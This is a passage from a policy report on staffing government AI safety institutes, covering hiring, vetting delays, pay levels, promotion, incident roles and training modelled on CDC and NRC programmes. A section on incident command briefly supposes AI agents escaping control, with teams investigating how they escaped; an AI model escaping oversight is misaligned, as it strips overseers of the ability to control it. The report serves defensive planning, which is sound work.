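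The Commission found that departments had made considerably fewer exceptions that July and August than in previous years, and it was "largely satisfied" with how they had handled them. It made six recommendations, including clearer justification for each exception and better tracking. When it checked again from December 2025, about half of the organisations had carried out the recommendations in full and the rest in part. The system is in fair shape, but tracking was still incomplete after a year, so the Commission can't be sure it knows about every exception.

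Owen, the Commission's chief executive, says that in UK AISI's case the Commission applied its principles with judgement and did not lower standards. She can point to the multiple technical and behavioural interviews, the regular reporting, and the publication of names, which answer part of the objection. Several interviews by people who know the field are good evidence that an appointee can do the job, and arguably better evidence than a well-written personal statement, but they can't show whether somebody better would have applied if they had seen an advert.

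However, a job filled by exception can still have been openly advertised. UK AISI advertises jobs publicly, and the Commission counts every secondment as an exception even when the department held a full competition to fill it. The published list doesn't show which of the 15 jobs the institute advertised. Adding that information would take almost no work and would settle much of the argument, because an exception made after a public advert and a common test is very different from one made after an informal approach.

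Publication is a safeguard because a newspaper can look up each name, but it happens only every six months, after people have started, and covers only the better-paid jobs. The favourable account of the scheme comes from the Commission and UK AISI, which designed it together and have an interest in its success.

### Tests and interviews

Technical applicants to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) send a CV and a short statement, take one or two skills tests, and then have two to four interviews, one of them with the leadership, according to the institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*. Non-technical applicants usually have only the interviews. The institute doesn't expect them to answer in a set format such as STAR (situation, task, action, result), which British civil service interviewers often use and outsiders tend to find confusing.

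The AI Security Institute's August 2026 advert for a *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems* lists five steps after the written application: a screening interview, a take-home exercise, a technical interview, a behavioural interview and, finally, half an hour with a senior leader. If each step takes a week to arrange and mark, the candidate waits more than a month for a decision. To match the companies' speed, a team would have to hold all the interviews within a day or two and keep an assessor free to mark the exercise overnight. The institute saves some time by reading applications as they arrive, though this favours people who apply early.

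The technical interview in this process is a discussion of the take-home exercise with somebody who already does the job. The discussion matters more now that AI tools can do much of a take-home test. UK AISI allows applicants to use AI but may reject those who present its work as their own. An assessor will learn more by asking why a candidate made a particular choice than by only marking the answer.

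Some of the best evidence on work tests comes from *How much technical talent is there?*, in which Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) looked for researchers inside consulting firms, which could supply evaluation teams with staff the teams would not have to hire. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine learning services and together employed about 3.3 million people. To count as research talent, a person had to be able to train a model from scratch, turn a written method into working code and find out why training had gone wrong.

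The researchers counted such people by running employees' LinkedIn profiles through keyword filters and, except at the largest firms, AI classifiers. They checked the method against 585 CVs that two human reviewers had rated by hand. Their central estimate is 1,121 people, or about one employee in 2,900, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. Half of them work in firms with fewer than 1,000 staff. The researchers detected nobody in 126 of the 403 firms.

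Their combined classifier recognised 79% of the experts and correctly rejected 93% of everyone else, but experts are so rare in these firms that most of the people it flags can still be non-experts. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a flagged person is an expert are the prior odds multiplied by 0.79/0.074, or about 10.7. The researchers assumed that one employee in ten was an expert in firms with under 100 staff, and one in a thousand in firms with over 10,000. A flagged profile is therefore right about 54% of the time in a small firm and only 1% in a giant one, so a recruiter with limited time should start with the small specialists. The estimate for the giant firms, about 400 people, also depends heavily on the assumed one in a thousand.

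Alongside the count, the researchers approached 97 firms about a paid two-month project and a three-day trial. Most of the 97 were not among the 403, so the trial tested the general idea more than the list. They reached 47 firms, received 20 applications and gave the trial to eight. Two full-time people from each firm had to build a new version of an "unlearning" method, which makes a model forget selected knowledge, and fit it into an existing set of tests. Two machine learning researchers marked the work, giving most weight to technical correctness and then to whether the experiments were rigorous and repeatable.

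Three of the eight firms scored over 90% and earned a full recommendation, two earned a conditional one, and three failed. The 63% pass rate comes from so few firms that the true rate for similar firms could be anywhere from about 24% to 91% (an exact 95% interval). It also covers only firms that had applied and passed an interview. The five suitable firms were about one in twenty of the 97 that the researchers approached. There was no comparison group of researchers from AI companies or universities, and building an unlearning method is not quite the same job as evaluating an unreleased model or reconstructing an incident.

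For comparison, AI agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 attempted the same task eight times each and scored 30–40%. Current models are much stronger than these 2025 models, so the gap has probably narrowed or closed. A team that copied this trial today would need to observe how a firm works as well as grade what it delivers.

The most important finding for small government teams may be that even highly competent firms wanted a senior outside researcher to set the goals and take responsibility for the direction of the work. Small firms said they had little spare capacity, and large ones wanted contracts above a minimum size. Consulting firms could therefore add engineers quickly, but they wouldn't supply the scarce senior researcher, and working with them would take some of that person's time.

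### The offer

Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the government struggles to recruit experts to test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). He wants the US testing centre (then called CAISI, now CAISSI) to recruit talented people for tours of duty. Tours of duty make sense for people who would accept lower pay for two years but not long term.

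The available pay figures for senior technical work measure different things, as the third column shows. They leave out company shares, which AI companies can give staff on top of a salary but governments can't.

| Who supplies the specialist | Amount | What it covers | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, top of its usual range | £145,000 a year | salary including a technical allowance; the employer's pension contribution adds about £21,600 | August 2026 |
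| CAISSI | about $350,000 a year | the Institute for Progress's estimate of what one senior specialist costs, with overheads | for the 2026 fiscal year |
| Consulting firms in the trial by Schons and colleagues | $45 to $350 an hour, or about $76,000 to $592,000 for a full year | a fee, which also pays for the firm's overheads and profit | July and August 2025 |

The full-year figures for the consulting firms assume 1,692 working hours, the British total used to calculate round-the-clock cover. At the upper end, a firm's engineer costs much more than a civil servant, but the team pays only for the weeks it needs. Fifteen weeks of 37.5 hours at $350 an hour cost about $197,000. Two of the eight firms did their trial for free, presumably hoping to win the longer contract.

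A team with a fixed budget has to choose between paying more and employing more people. CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 28 specialists at $350,000 each or 20 at $500,000. FedScoop reports that a bill in Congress would provide $20 million a year, and that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. At $350,000 each, these sums would pay for 57 and 285 people. Even with a larger budget, civil service rules may cap what the centre can offer any one person.

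The EU AI Office also reportedly struggled to hire in 2025. This fits the argument in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) that supervising AI agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to provide, though slow procedures may explain the hiring trouble as much as pay does.

Pay also affects how quickly a team can hire. A candidate who would lose a third of their income by joining a government team has reason to take a few weeks to decide, and other offers arrive in that time. If the salary isn't negotiable, as is often the case in government, the team should state it in the advert. UK AISI does this and probably loses some applicants as a result, but mostly people who would have turned the job down after three interviews.

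### Vetting

Everyone UK AISI appoints needs a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard before starting. Some jobs also require one of three higher levels of vetting, which are, in rising order, the Counter Terrorist Check, Security Check (SC) clearance and Developed Vetting. Many jobs require none of these three.

The institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, and it sponsors their visas. Applicants for non-technical jobs have to meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for instance by being a Commonwealth citizen or having settled status in Britain.

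Residence requirements exclude more candidates. Developed Vetting usually requires ten or more years in the country. For SC, UK AISI's careers page mentions two or more years of recent residence, while the August advert, for a job that requires SC, says applicants should normally have lived in Britain for the past five. Both leave room for exceptions, but a candidate who has lived in London for three years would apply after reading the careers page and might give up after reading the advert.

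These rules can exclude the people the team most wants. Most leading AI companies are American, and a British engineer who has spent six years at one of them in San Francisco will know a great deal about unreleased models but have no recent residence in Britain. A foreign researcher who has just finished a doctorate in Edinburgh would easily meet the two-year threshold. The rules make sense because vetting officers can check someone's recent life much more easily if they spent it in Britain, but they mean that candidates with experience at the companies will often not get clearance quickly.

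The best recent evidence on hiring delays comes from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, which lost about a third of its staff after January 2025 and began to rebuild in the summer of 2026. On 9 June its acting director, Nick Andersen, announced plans to hire 329 people and expected to have made about 180 tentative offers by the end of the month (MeriTalk's *CISA Begins Hiring Push for 329 Employees*). Later that month the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told Congress that he wanted to hire about 600 people and that rebuilding would take 12 months or longer (MeriTalk's *Mullin*).

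By 9 September, about 250 people had passed CISA's screening and accepted jobs but were still waiting for clearance, Andersen told reporters (Smalley, 2026, *CISA head says agency must change quickly*). Anyone in that queue who got an offer in June had been waiting at least ten weeks. In late November the White House announced that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected over 400 more in the coming months (IBTimes UK, *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*). If all 200 or so started after the September count, CISA was taking on about 18 people a week and would need three months to get through a queue of 250. If they had started at an even rate since June, it would need about seven months.

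These figures are rough, because some of the delay may be unrelated to clearance and some of the 200 may never have been in the queue. They are still useful because CISA had political support and permission to hire. The White House says the agency waived the usual limits on its hiring. This got people to an accepted offer, but they then had to wait at the next step.

CISA is only partly comparable to the AI teams, because it needs to clear far more people at once than CAISSI or UK AISI ever would. Its recruits also had reason to hesitate because the administration's 2027 fiscal year budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more of the agency's jobs while it was promising to hire 600. But each delay hurts a small team more. Three recruits waiting for clearance would leave CAISSI about as short-handed as the planned move of three officials to the White House.

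A team can lose less time to vetting by separating work that needs clearance from work that doesn't. Testing a public model for hacking skills, building test environments and reading transcripts are often commercially sensitive but not classified, so a recruit could start on them while vetting continues. Classified threat reports and some of the work on biological weapons would have to wait. This separation works better for evaluation than for incident response, where an investigator may need an intelligence agency's evidence on the first morning of an incident.

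New recruits arrive too late to help in a surge, however fast the team hires. The incidents in the earlier calculations lasted three weeks. Even if a team advertised on the first day, chose somebody within a week under a class approval, and the recruit had no notice period to serve, a clearance wait like the one at CISA would keep that person off sensitive work until at least two months after the investigation had ended.

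## Grades, pay levels and promotion in a small team

Because hiring is so slow, a team depends heavily on keeping its current staff and helping them improve, and how it grades them affects both. A grade is a rank with a pay range. In most civil services it also determines how much authority someone has in an incident and what the next step in their career will be.

Tying pay, authority and career to a single grade works tolerably in a department of several thousand people, where somebody senior leaves every week, but badly in a team of thirty. A biologist may deserve a pay rise in a year when nobody above her is leaving, and the highest-ranking engineer may be the wrong person to run an investigation. Governments have been trying to loosen this link since at least 1980.

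### UK AISI's levels

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) puts its technical staff on five levels, numbered 3 to 7. Each salary combines a civil service base with a technical allowance. AISI's careers page describes the allowance as ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. The one practical difference is that the employer's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base. The 2026 figures below come from AISI's August advert for a technical programme manager, and the 2025 figures from its advert for a research lead.

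| Level | Total salary, 2025 and 2026 | Base, 2025 | Base, 2026 | Allowance, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £35,720 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £42,495 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £55,805 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 |
| 7 | £145,000 | £68,770 | £74,605 | £70,395 |

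Total salaries haven't changed for at least two years. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Senior Software Engineer (AI Safety Institute)* (2024), an advert for Levels 3 to 6, already offered £65,000 to £135,000. Between 2025 and 2026 the institute raised base pay by 8–12% and cut the allowance by the same cash amount. At Level 7 this added about £1,690 a year to the pension contribution but nothing to the total salary. Anyone who has stayed at the top of a level since 2024 has therefore had a pay cut after inflation.

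Promotion matters a great deal in this structure because each level below 7 spans £10,000, with a £10,000 gap before the next. A researcher at the top of Level 4 can therefore earn more only by reaching Level 5. Level 7 has a single rate and no level above it. Levels 6 and 7 share a base salary, which suggests that both belong to the same civil service grade and that the institute created the extra level by raising the allowance.

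Most government technologists come under the Government Digital and Data Capability Framework (formerly DDaT), which defines standard roles and allows a skills-related payment on top of base salary. For example, the UK Intelligence Services' *Platform Engineer* advert offers £66,332 plus a possible skills payment. UK AISI keeps its technical jobs outside the framework, on the grounds that they need deep expertise in frontier AI.

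Engineers who do other work at the institute don't get the higher rates. The AI Security Institute's *Workplace Technology Engineer* advert offers £56,850 to £68,570 for building internal software, much of it using AI, and new entrants normally start at the bottom of that range. The top of the range is £16,430 below the minimum for Level 4. The difference is defensible because AI companies compete hardest for researchers, but the two sorts of engineer may write fairly similar code in the same office.

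Some specialists also earn more than senior managers. The deputy director who runs recruitment, finance and security, and sits on the executive committee, gets between £81,000 and £117,800 according to the AI Safety Institute's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, an advert from spring 2026. That is less than the lowest salary at Level 6. So specialists at UK AISI don't need to take a job like this for the money, though the institute may find it harder to tempt a good researcher into one. (The advert also counts around 250 staff, against about 200 in the director's advert two months later. The two may treat people on loan differently.)

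According to the same advert, all staff go through 360-degree feedback, in which colleagues at all levels comment on their work, and calibration panels then compare the results across teams. Calibration helps a manager who has only two or three biologists and can't tell whether "excellent" means the same thing in the cyber team. The feedback is likely to be less frank in a small group, where people can guess who wrote what. The AI Security Institute has its own people team, but its *People Operations Lead* has to work with the department's HR staff and the trade unions on changes, so the levels are probably slow to alter.

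Candidates can learn from these adverts what Level 6 pays, but not how someone at Level 4 reaches it or whether a colleague has to leave to make room. The 2024 advert offered contracts of 18 to 24 months, which leaves time for perhaps one promotion decision.

### Wider bands: China Lake and NIST

The standard American federal pay scale, the General Schedule, has 15 grades, and staff move up steps within each grade almost automatically over time. In 1980 the US Navy published a plan to replace this system at two laboratories, in a trial named after one of them, China Lake in California. The Navy grouped occupations into five career paths and merged the grades into six broad pay bands. Managers could then raise a good engineer's pay within a band without moving them to a new job. Congress made the arrangement permanent in 1994, according to *Alternative Personnel Systems*, a federal list of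 such schemes.

*NIST Personnel Management Demonstration Project* (Cassady, 1991) reports that at the second laboratory, the Naval Ocean Systems Center, 35% of employees supported the trial in its second year and 29% opposed it. By 1989 support had risen to 71% and opposition had fallen to 11%. Some of the change may have come from opponents leaving and from new staff who knew what they were joining.

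The cost was more disputed. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal personnel policy and had the trial evaluated, put the extra cost at about 6% over nine years. It attributed this to higher starting salaries, a larger budget for pay rises and one-off payments at the changeover, not to the bands themselves. OPM had an interest in that conclusion. But it also found that the comparison laboratories, which kept the old grades, had been promoting people faster and had caught up on salary costs. Keeping narrow grades didn't hold costs down either, because managers who can raise someone's pay only through promotion tend to promote them.

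The standards institute NIST, CAISSI's parent body, started a similar system in January 1988. It has four career paths, and the one for scientists and engineers runs as follows:

| Band | Career stage |
|---|---|
| I | Student trainee |
| II | Developing researcher, usually a new graduate |
| III | Independent researcher; people with doctorates start here |
| IV | Supervisor or senior expert |
| V | Manager or nationally recognised authority |

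A graduate passes through four levels on the way to the top, compared with eight under the General Schedule. A scientist in Band IV can advance as a manager or as an expert who manages nobody. A few experts become NIST Fellows, who rank above Band V.

Within a band, pay depends on the annual review. Under the 1991 version, supervisors scored each employee out of 100 points. A more senior manager then ranked people in the same career path and divided a fixed pool of money according to rank. The pool was the money NIST had previously spent on automatic steps and on promotions between grades that the bands had merged. Total spending therefore stayed within the old budget, and a larger rise for one person left less for colleagues.

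For a small team, the most relevant finding is that 61% of NIST staff surveyed in 1987 agreed that the General Schedule's grading had limited their progress, while 21% said this of the new system in 1989. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called the evaluation unsound, partly because the 1987 survey was by telephone and reached 96% of staff, while the 1989 survey was a written questionnaire that only 57% returned.

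The gap in response rates can't account for the whole fall. Even if everybody who didn't answer the 1989 questionnaire had felt blocked, the share would have been 55%, still a little below the 59% of all staff who had definitely complained in 1987. However, people may answer differently on paper, and GAO objected that the evaluators hadn't shown that their comparison sites were suitable. The bands probably made staff feel less stuck, but the surveys don't show how much.

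Later official evaluations are weaker evidence than they seem. The Department of Commerce's *Summative Year Technical Report* (2018), on the department's own trial of the same approach, found a positive link between pay and performance every year. Managers award the pay on the basis of the performance scores, so a link is expected and doesn't show that anyone worked better as a result. The Office of Personnel Management's *Alternative Personnel Systems in Practice and a Guide to the Future* (2005) calls the government's experience successful, but OPM was then arguing for performance pay across the whole government.

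NIST still classifies jobs by career path and band, and raises pay through an annual bonus, an increase in base salary or both. CAISI's permanent staff presumably come under the same rules, which would give the centre a career ladder, but its small size makes the pay rules hard to apply. NIST usually set up pay pools, in which staff compete for the same money, at the level of a division. The group had to be large enough for a meaningful ranking and small enough for one manager to know everyone's work. A centre of thirty would be a single pool, with chemists competing against engineers. Even in the larger institute, staff disliked the appraisals more than any other part of the system, so NIST redesigned them in 1991.

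### Paying for skill

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) went further and abolished grades for some of its cybersecurity staff. Congress gave it the power to do so in 2014. The department's rule setting up the new system, *Cybersecurity Talent Management System* (2021), took effect that November.

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses a rank-in-person system for its cybersecurity staff, which means that rank belongs to the employee and not the position, as it does for an army captain. DHS assesses applicants' skills with online tests, simulations and interviews, then creates a position around each person it hires. The position ends when that person leaves. The *DHS Cybersecurity Service + Cybersecurity Talent Management System Frequently Asked Questions* explains that staff can get a rise without changing position. At least once a year, managers consider whether an employee's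 skills and influence on the work justify more pay. Nobody gets a rise for length of service.

DHS also keeps three reviews separate. An appraisal records only pass or fail, a "mission impact" review informs pay, and a development review covers training. Separating them seems wise, because people are more open about what they can't do when their pay doesn't depend on the conversation. DHS still has a hierarchy, with staff sorted into "work and career structures", which it describes as analogous to classes and grades.

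The system has produced few hires. By June 2024 the department had made 345 offers and filled 189 positions, according to Government Executive's *DHS cyber hiring program got off on the wrong foot, CIO says* (2024). The department's inspector general later reported several hundred hires since 2021, against an expected 2,000 (FEDagent's *DHS Hiring Practices Undermine Law Enforcement Staffing Surge*). DHS had received about $62 million to design and set up the system before it hired anyone. That is roughly $330,000 for each of the 189 people, nearly what a senior AI specialist costs for a year by the Institute for Progress's estimate.

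DHS reported a two-year retention rate of 94%, and about half the hires were entry-level (ExecutiveGov's *DHS CIO Eric Hysen Aims to Grow Cybersecurity Hiring Program*). The retention figure deserves little weight because the first hire took six months, so hardly anybody could have served two years by June 2024. It more likely describes how few people had left in the system's first two years, when most had only just arrived.

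Some of the department's agencies like the system. The immigration agency's acting technology chief said in late 2025 that he wanted to use it more because it paid people what they were worth (Nextgov's *ICE — overwhelmed with applicants — leans on cyber talent program to speed tech* (2025)). Nobody seems to have tested whether it works better than ordinary grades. GAO's *Cybersecurity Workforce Management* reviewed how several departments managed their cybersecurity staff and found that none had evaluated its own remedies for staffing problems.

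The slow start is a stronger argument against building a pay system from scratch than against paying for skill. A team of thirty could never recoup $62 million or wait seven years for a new system. If it wants skill-based pay, it should adopt the rules of a larger body, as CAISI can with NIST's, or add an allowance to existing grades, as UK AISI has done.

### Why promotion slows when people stay

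Suppose a team of 30 has 10 juniors, 12 specialists, 6 seniors and 2 principals. A fifth of each grade leaves every year, and the team fills every post above junior by promoting someone from the grade below.

In an average year 1.2 seniors and 0.4 principals leave. Each departure opens one senior post, because a senior moves up to replace a departing principal. The 1.6 openings allow 13% of the 12 specialists to be promoted each year. If the team keeps people better and only a tenth leave each year, there are 0.8 openings and the rate falls to 7%. In general, the promotion rate out of a grade is the leaving rate times the number of people above that grade, divided by the number in it, or 0.2 × 8/12 here.

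| Grade | Staff | Promoted each year if a fifth leave | Promoted each year if a tenth leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 10 | 4 (40%) | 2 (20%) |
| Specialist | 12 | 1.6 (13%) | 0.8 (7%) |
| Senior | 6 | 0.4 (7%) | 0.2 (3%) |
| Principal | 2 | none | none |

Better retention doesn't change the share of specialists who eventually become seniors, but it lengthens the average time spent as a specialist from three years to six. At the higher leaving rate, 1.6 specialists are promoted and 2.4 leave each year. At the lower rate, 0.8 are promoted and 1.2 leave. In both cases, 40% reach the next grade. Ambitious people are unlikely to wait six years when they could get a senior title elsewhere in a month, so this may reverse part of the improvement in retention.

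Promotion also depends on luck, which averages don't show. If departures are independent, the chance that none of the eight people above the specialists leaves in a given year is 17% at the higher departure rate and 43% at the lower. So in nearly half of all years, the well-run team could not promote any of its 12 specialists. A post that does open may be for a biologist when the person who deserves promotion is an engineer. And if the team hires outsiders for half its senior openings, the promotion rate for insiders halves again.

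Growth hides how slow promotion would be if the team stayed the same size. A team that loses a tenth of its staff each year but grows by a tenth, with the same share of staff at each grade, promotes people as fast as one that loses a fifth and stays the same size. UK AISI has grown quickly since 2023, and its staff have only worked there during that growth. Once the budget levels off, promotions could drop by half within a year without any change in policy.

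### Ways round the shortage of vacancies

A technical ladder at least lets staff advance without becoming managers. UK AISI has the beginnings of one in Levels 6 and 7, and its *Software Engineering Manager, Platform* treats managing people and leading the technical work as different roles. The top of this ladder may be the post described in the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, which requires a substantial record of original research. But the holder must also lead the institute jointly with the director, build the organisation, advise ministers and deal with the companies, so the job is largely management.

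A ladder doesn't create more senior posts by itself, either. If the team may have only two principals, the specialists wait just as long for promotion whether or not those two manage anyone. In 1991 NIST had 20 Fellows for 1,745 scientists and engineers, and the government allowed 517 such posts in total.

Promoting people when they have shown the required skill, without waiting for a vacancy, means that a small team's few vacancies no longer limit promotion, but the team gradually becomes more senior. If the illustrative team kept its old promotion rates after departures had halved, after many years it would have about 6 juniors, 10 specialists, 8 seniors and between 5 and 6 principals. At the midpoints of UK AISI's Levels 3 to 6, its pay bill would rise from £2.70 million to £2.96 million, or about 10%.

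That looks like good value, because the team would have three fewer people a year to recruit, vet and train, and would gain several who could lead an investigation. Having fewer juniors matters less now that AI tools do much of the routine work. The greater risk is that promotion standards slip. Without a fixed number of senior posts, a manager can no longer cite the limit when refusing a promotion, and turning down a colleague of five years becomes a personal judgement. Inviting an assessor from another country's institute onto the panel would help, since an outsider wouldn't have to work with the candidate afterwards.

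A temporary move to another agency can give people new work when there is no promotion to offer, but the evidence on such moves is discouraging. In 2022 Congress set up a programme that let federal cyber staff spend six to twelve months at another agency and then return to their old job. GAO's *Cyber Workforce* (2026) found that agencies advertised at least 106 places and received 634 applications, but only eight people went. Agencies have advertised no places since 2024, and the programme expires in June 2027.

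Many applicants hadn't obtained their own agency's approval, which the rules required, and others lacked the necessary experience. Almost all the places were for fairly senior staff, so the junior people who had most to learn couldn't fill them. Managers also found it easier to rotate people internally than to send their best staff elsewhere. An AI team with only three forensic analysts would find it even harder to give one up for a year. OPM, which ran the programme, recommended incentives for the home agencies but never introduced any.

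Pay systems can also make it harder for staff to move between employers. DHS doesn't allow outside staff to join its cybersecurity service on a temporary detail, and federal employees who move into it permanently have no guaranteed way back to their old post. British departments handle this better, because a civil servant who joins UK AISI on loan agrees the terms with both employers beforehand, including the grade on return.

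A shared profession would make a specialist's rank count in every department. Britain's digital framework partly does this. Justice Digital's *Onsite Support Engineer (VIP)*, for example, ties an ordinary Ministry of Justice job to a role the framework defines for the whole of government. Even there, only the ministry's own staff can keep a specialist grade when they move sideways. UK AISI can pay more by staying outside the framework, but its levels mean little elsewhere. A Level 5 engineer on £105,000 who transferred to a department that matched only the base salary would take a 41% pay cut, to £61,620.

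Ten pooled teams with the same mix of grades and the same leaving rate would still promote 7% of their specialists each year, because the rate depends on proportions and not on size. Pooling would nearly eliminate years with no vacancy and make it more likely that an opening suited someone's field. It would speed up promotion only if the other organisations were growing or had more senior posts per specialist than the AI team. The cheapest useful step is probably to publish a table matching the AI institutes' levels to grades in the national cybersecurity agency and the ministries they work with. People could then see where they might go next without either side changing what it pays.

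### Grade and role in an incident

Grade need not determine who is in charge when an agent escapes. Emergency services and many software companies assign roles for the duration of an incident, regardless of rank. A commander sets priorities, calls people in and makes the decisions. A technical lead directs the investigation, and a scribe records what happened, and who decided what and when.

If only the two principals in the illustrative team could command incidents, each would be on call every other week, twice Google's limit of a quarter of working time. Opening the role to the six seniors makes eight people, which is just enough to keep a commander and a technical lead on call at once within that limit, with no cover for holidays or illness. The team therefore has to train some of its specialists to command as well.

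Separating the roles also lets the strongest researcher, who best understands how an agent escaped, read its transcripts instead of answering calls from a ministry. A steady case manager two grades below may make a better commander. Scribing suits a junior, who hears every decision and the reasons for it and so gains some of the experience lost to automated triage.

The director should write down the commander's powers before an incident. They might include taking colleagues off evaluations, stopping a test and demanding logs from the developer, while the director still decides whether to brief ministers or name a company in public. Officials and company executives tend to judge by rank, so a Level 4 engineer with no written authority may have trouble getting a vice-president to return a call. Within the team, it is awkward for a Level 7 researcher to take instructions from somebody who earns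 £50,000 less, but people find this easier after they have practised it a few times.

Pay can also be tied to the role. DHS gives its cybersecurity staff no overtime pay or time off in lieu, but it can make cash payments for work at unexpected times or for unusually long periods. UK AISI's adverts list no on-call or incident payment. Its *Expression of Interest* for researchers interested in controls and forensics for future AI agents offers the standard five levels and allowances. A flat payment for each week on call, and another for each week spent on an incident, would reward the extra work without using up a promotion.

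Work as incident commander should still count at the next review, or people will learn to avoid the rota. The panel needs to judge it carefully, because major incidents are rare and luck decides who is on call for them. Comparing how candidates handled exercises as well as real incidents would reduce the effect of that luck.

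## Training and keeping skills current

American nuclear inspectors have up to 24 months to qualify. The appointments UK AISI has published under its class approval last 24 months in total, so a recruit who took that long would be ready to work alone only as the appointment ended. AI safety teams have to train people much faster, and they have few incidents to train them on.

Adverts and official reports contain much more information about UK AISI's hiring and pay than about how it trains its own staff. The most useful models come from two American agencies that have trained small groups of experts for decades. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sends trainees to real outbreaks after about a month in the classroom. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its inspectors permission, in stages, to work alone, and most of them appear before a panel at the end.

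### The first month

The CDC has run the Epidemic Intelligence Service, a two-year fellowship for doctors, vets, nurses and scientists, since 1951. It opens with a course of about four weeks on disease surveillance, outbreak investigation, communication and emergency response, according to *Epidemic Intelligence Service Alumni in Public Health Leadership Roles* (So, Winquist and colleagues, 2022). *Epidemic Assistance by the Epidemic Intelligence Service* reports that classroom teaching made up only about 5% of the fellowship in the decade to 2014. The course can be short because trainees already know the science and only need to learn the job.

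Resident inspectors, who work full-time at one nuclear power station, finish the first of their three training phases in a few weeks, mostly by self-study (NRC's *General Overview of the C-17 Resident Inspector Training and Qualification Program* (2025)). They learn to move around a plant safely, recognise allegations of rule-breaking there, and deal with journalists. With a mentor, they also watch the NRC respond to an exercise or a real emergency, or at least talk through the response with the emergency staff.

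An engineer who joins an AI team from a company is in much the same position as a new EIS officer. They can build a test, but they may not know what the agreements with developers allow, how to keep evidence or what a minister needs to hear. A four-week course would cover most of this, and recruits could take it while they wait for clearance.

### Supervised work on real cases

After the course, EIS officers work at a CDC centre or a health department under an experienced supervisor. Many supervisors are former officers. Each officer must take part in a field investigation, evaluate a surveillance system, analyse public health data and present their own work. In the 2025 fiscal year, officers helped Texas investigate a measles outbreak, Alabama investigate deaths and severe reactions after antibiotic injections, and Wyoming trace guests exposed to bats at a national park lodge, according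 to CDC's *Epidemic Intelligence Service 2025 Annual Update* (2026).

The CDC chose 47 of 340 applicants as officers for the class of 2025 and 40 of 274 for the class of 2026, about one in seven each time. Of the 95 officers serving in February 2026, 53 worked at the CDC and most of the other 42 worked with state, local or tribal health bodies.

About 90% of EIS graduates stay in public health work. So and colleagues also looked at 353 people who had held one of five kinds of leadership post, mostly between 2000 and 2016, and found that 185 (52%) were EIS alumni. Alumni held 70 of the 78 jobs as CDC field officers in state and city health departments. Without those jobs the share is about 42%, which is still high for such a small programme.

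It is hard to say how much of this success comes from the training. Because So and colleagues started from the leaders and looked back, they couldn't tell what share of all alumni became leaders. They also didn't compare officers with the applicants the CDC turned down, many of whom probably did well too. Most of the evaluators worked at the CDC.

Evaluations of similar schemes elsewhere have the same weakness. Many of the evaluations covered by a 2025 review, *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs*, concluded in general terms that a programme had met its objectives. *Thirty years of an advanced field epidemiology training programme* (Brinkwirth, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a German programme using its records, a graduate survey and a workshop with health officials. These sources can show what graduates did, but not what they would have done without the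 training.

*Strengthening field epidemiology capacity in Canada*, a 2026 evaluation, shows how much practice trainees get. They investigated 145 outbreaks, or about six each if the figure covers only the 24 graduates who answered the survey and about four each if it covers all 35 who finished between 2018 and 2023.

An AI team could easily match that with evaluations, since UK AISI tests more than one model a month. Incidents are scarcer. A team that handled six a year and attached one trainee to each could give two recruits three apiece. But AI teams, unlike epidemiologists, can run the same case again. A recruit can repeat an old evaluation, or reconstruct an incident from its logs, and compare the answer with the one the team reached, provided the developer still allows access to the model.

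Training a recruit mainly requires the supervisor's time. The NRC tells its regional managers to give mentors adequate time away from their normal inspections. A team with only two or three people able to lead an investigation will find this hard, and it probably shouldn't take on more recruits at once than it has mentors.

### The cuts of 2025

In February 2025, the EIS class of 2024 learned that termination emails would arrive that afternoon, The Japan Times reported. The EIS then had about 140 officers in two classes. The administration apparently reversed the decision within days, according to CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies*. Anne Schuchat, a former deputy director of the CDC, still feared that the next class might be half the usual size (Healio's *CDC disease detectives remain in their positions, agency says* (2025)). The health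 department later gave the CDC an exemption to hire that class, CBS News reported. In October, 70 officers were among the CDC staff laid off in a new round of cuts, according to Food Safety Magazine, but the agency quickly reversed their layoffs (BioSpace's *Chaos at CDC Continues as Hundreds Fired, Rehired*).

The scheme survived, but the two classes serving in February 2026 had a third fewer officers than the two serving a year earlier. Applications fell by a fifth between the class of 2025 and the class of 2026, whose application period was due to open a few weeks after the first dismissal notices. The cuts probably explain some of that fall, but not the longer decline from over 500 applicants a year in the decade to 2014. The number of doctors in the new class also fell, from 15 to nine.

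Trainees are easy to dismiss because they are recent hires. About 30 of the officers initially kept their jobs only because the Public Health Service had hired them through a different process. An AI team that wants to train people in yearly classes should therefore check their terms of employment carefully, since losing one class of a two-year program removes half its trainees.

### Permission to work alone

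Under NRC's *Qualification Program for Reactor Inspectors* (2025), trainees first complete basic study and practical tasks, and their supervisor certifies them for limited work. They can then do parts of an inspection under close supervision, but NRC doesn't expect them to reach conclusions independently or speak for the agency. After further general training and specialist training in an area such as cybersecurity or fire protection, a board of at least three people questions them for about two hours. The chair can't be the candidate's supervisor. The board asks mostly about scenarios to learn how candidates would act, and it can pass them, set further work or recommend against another attempt.

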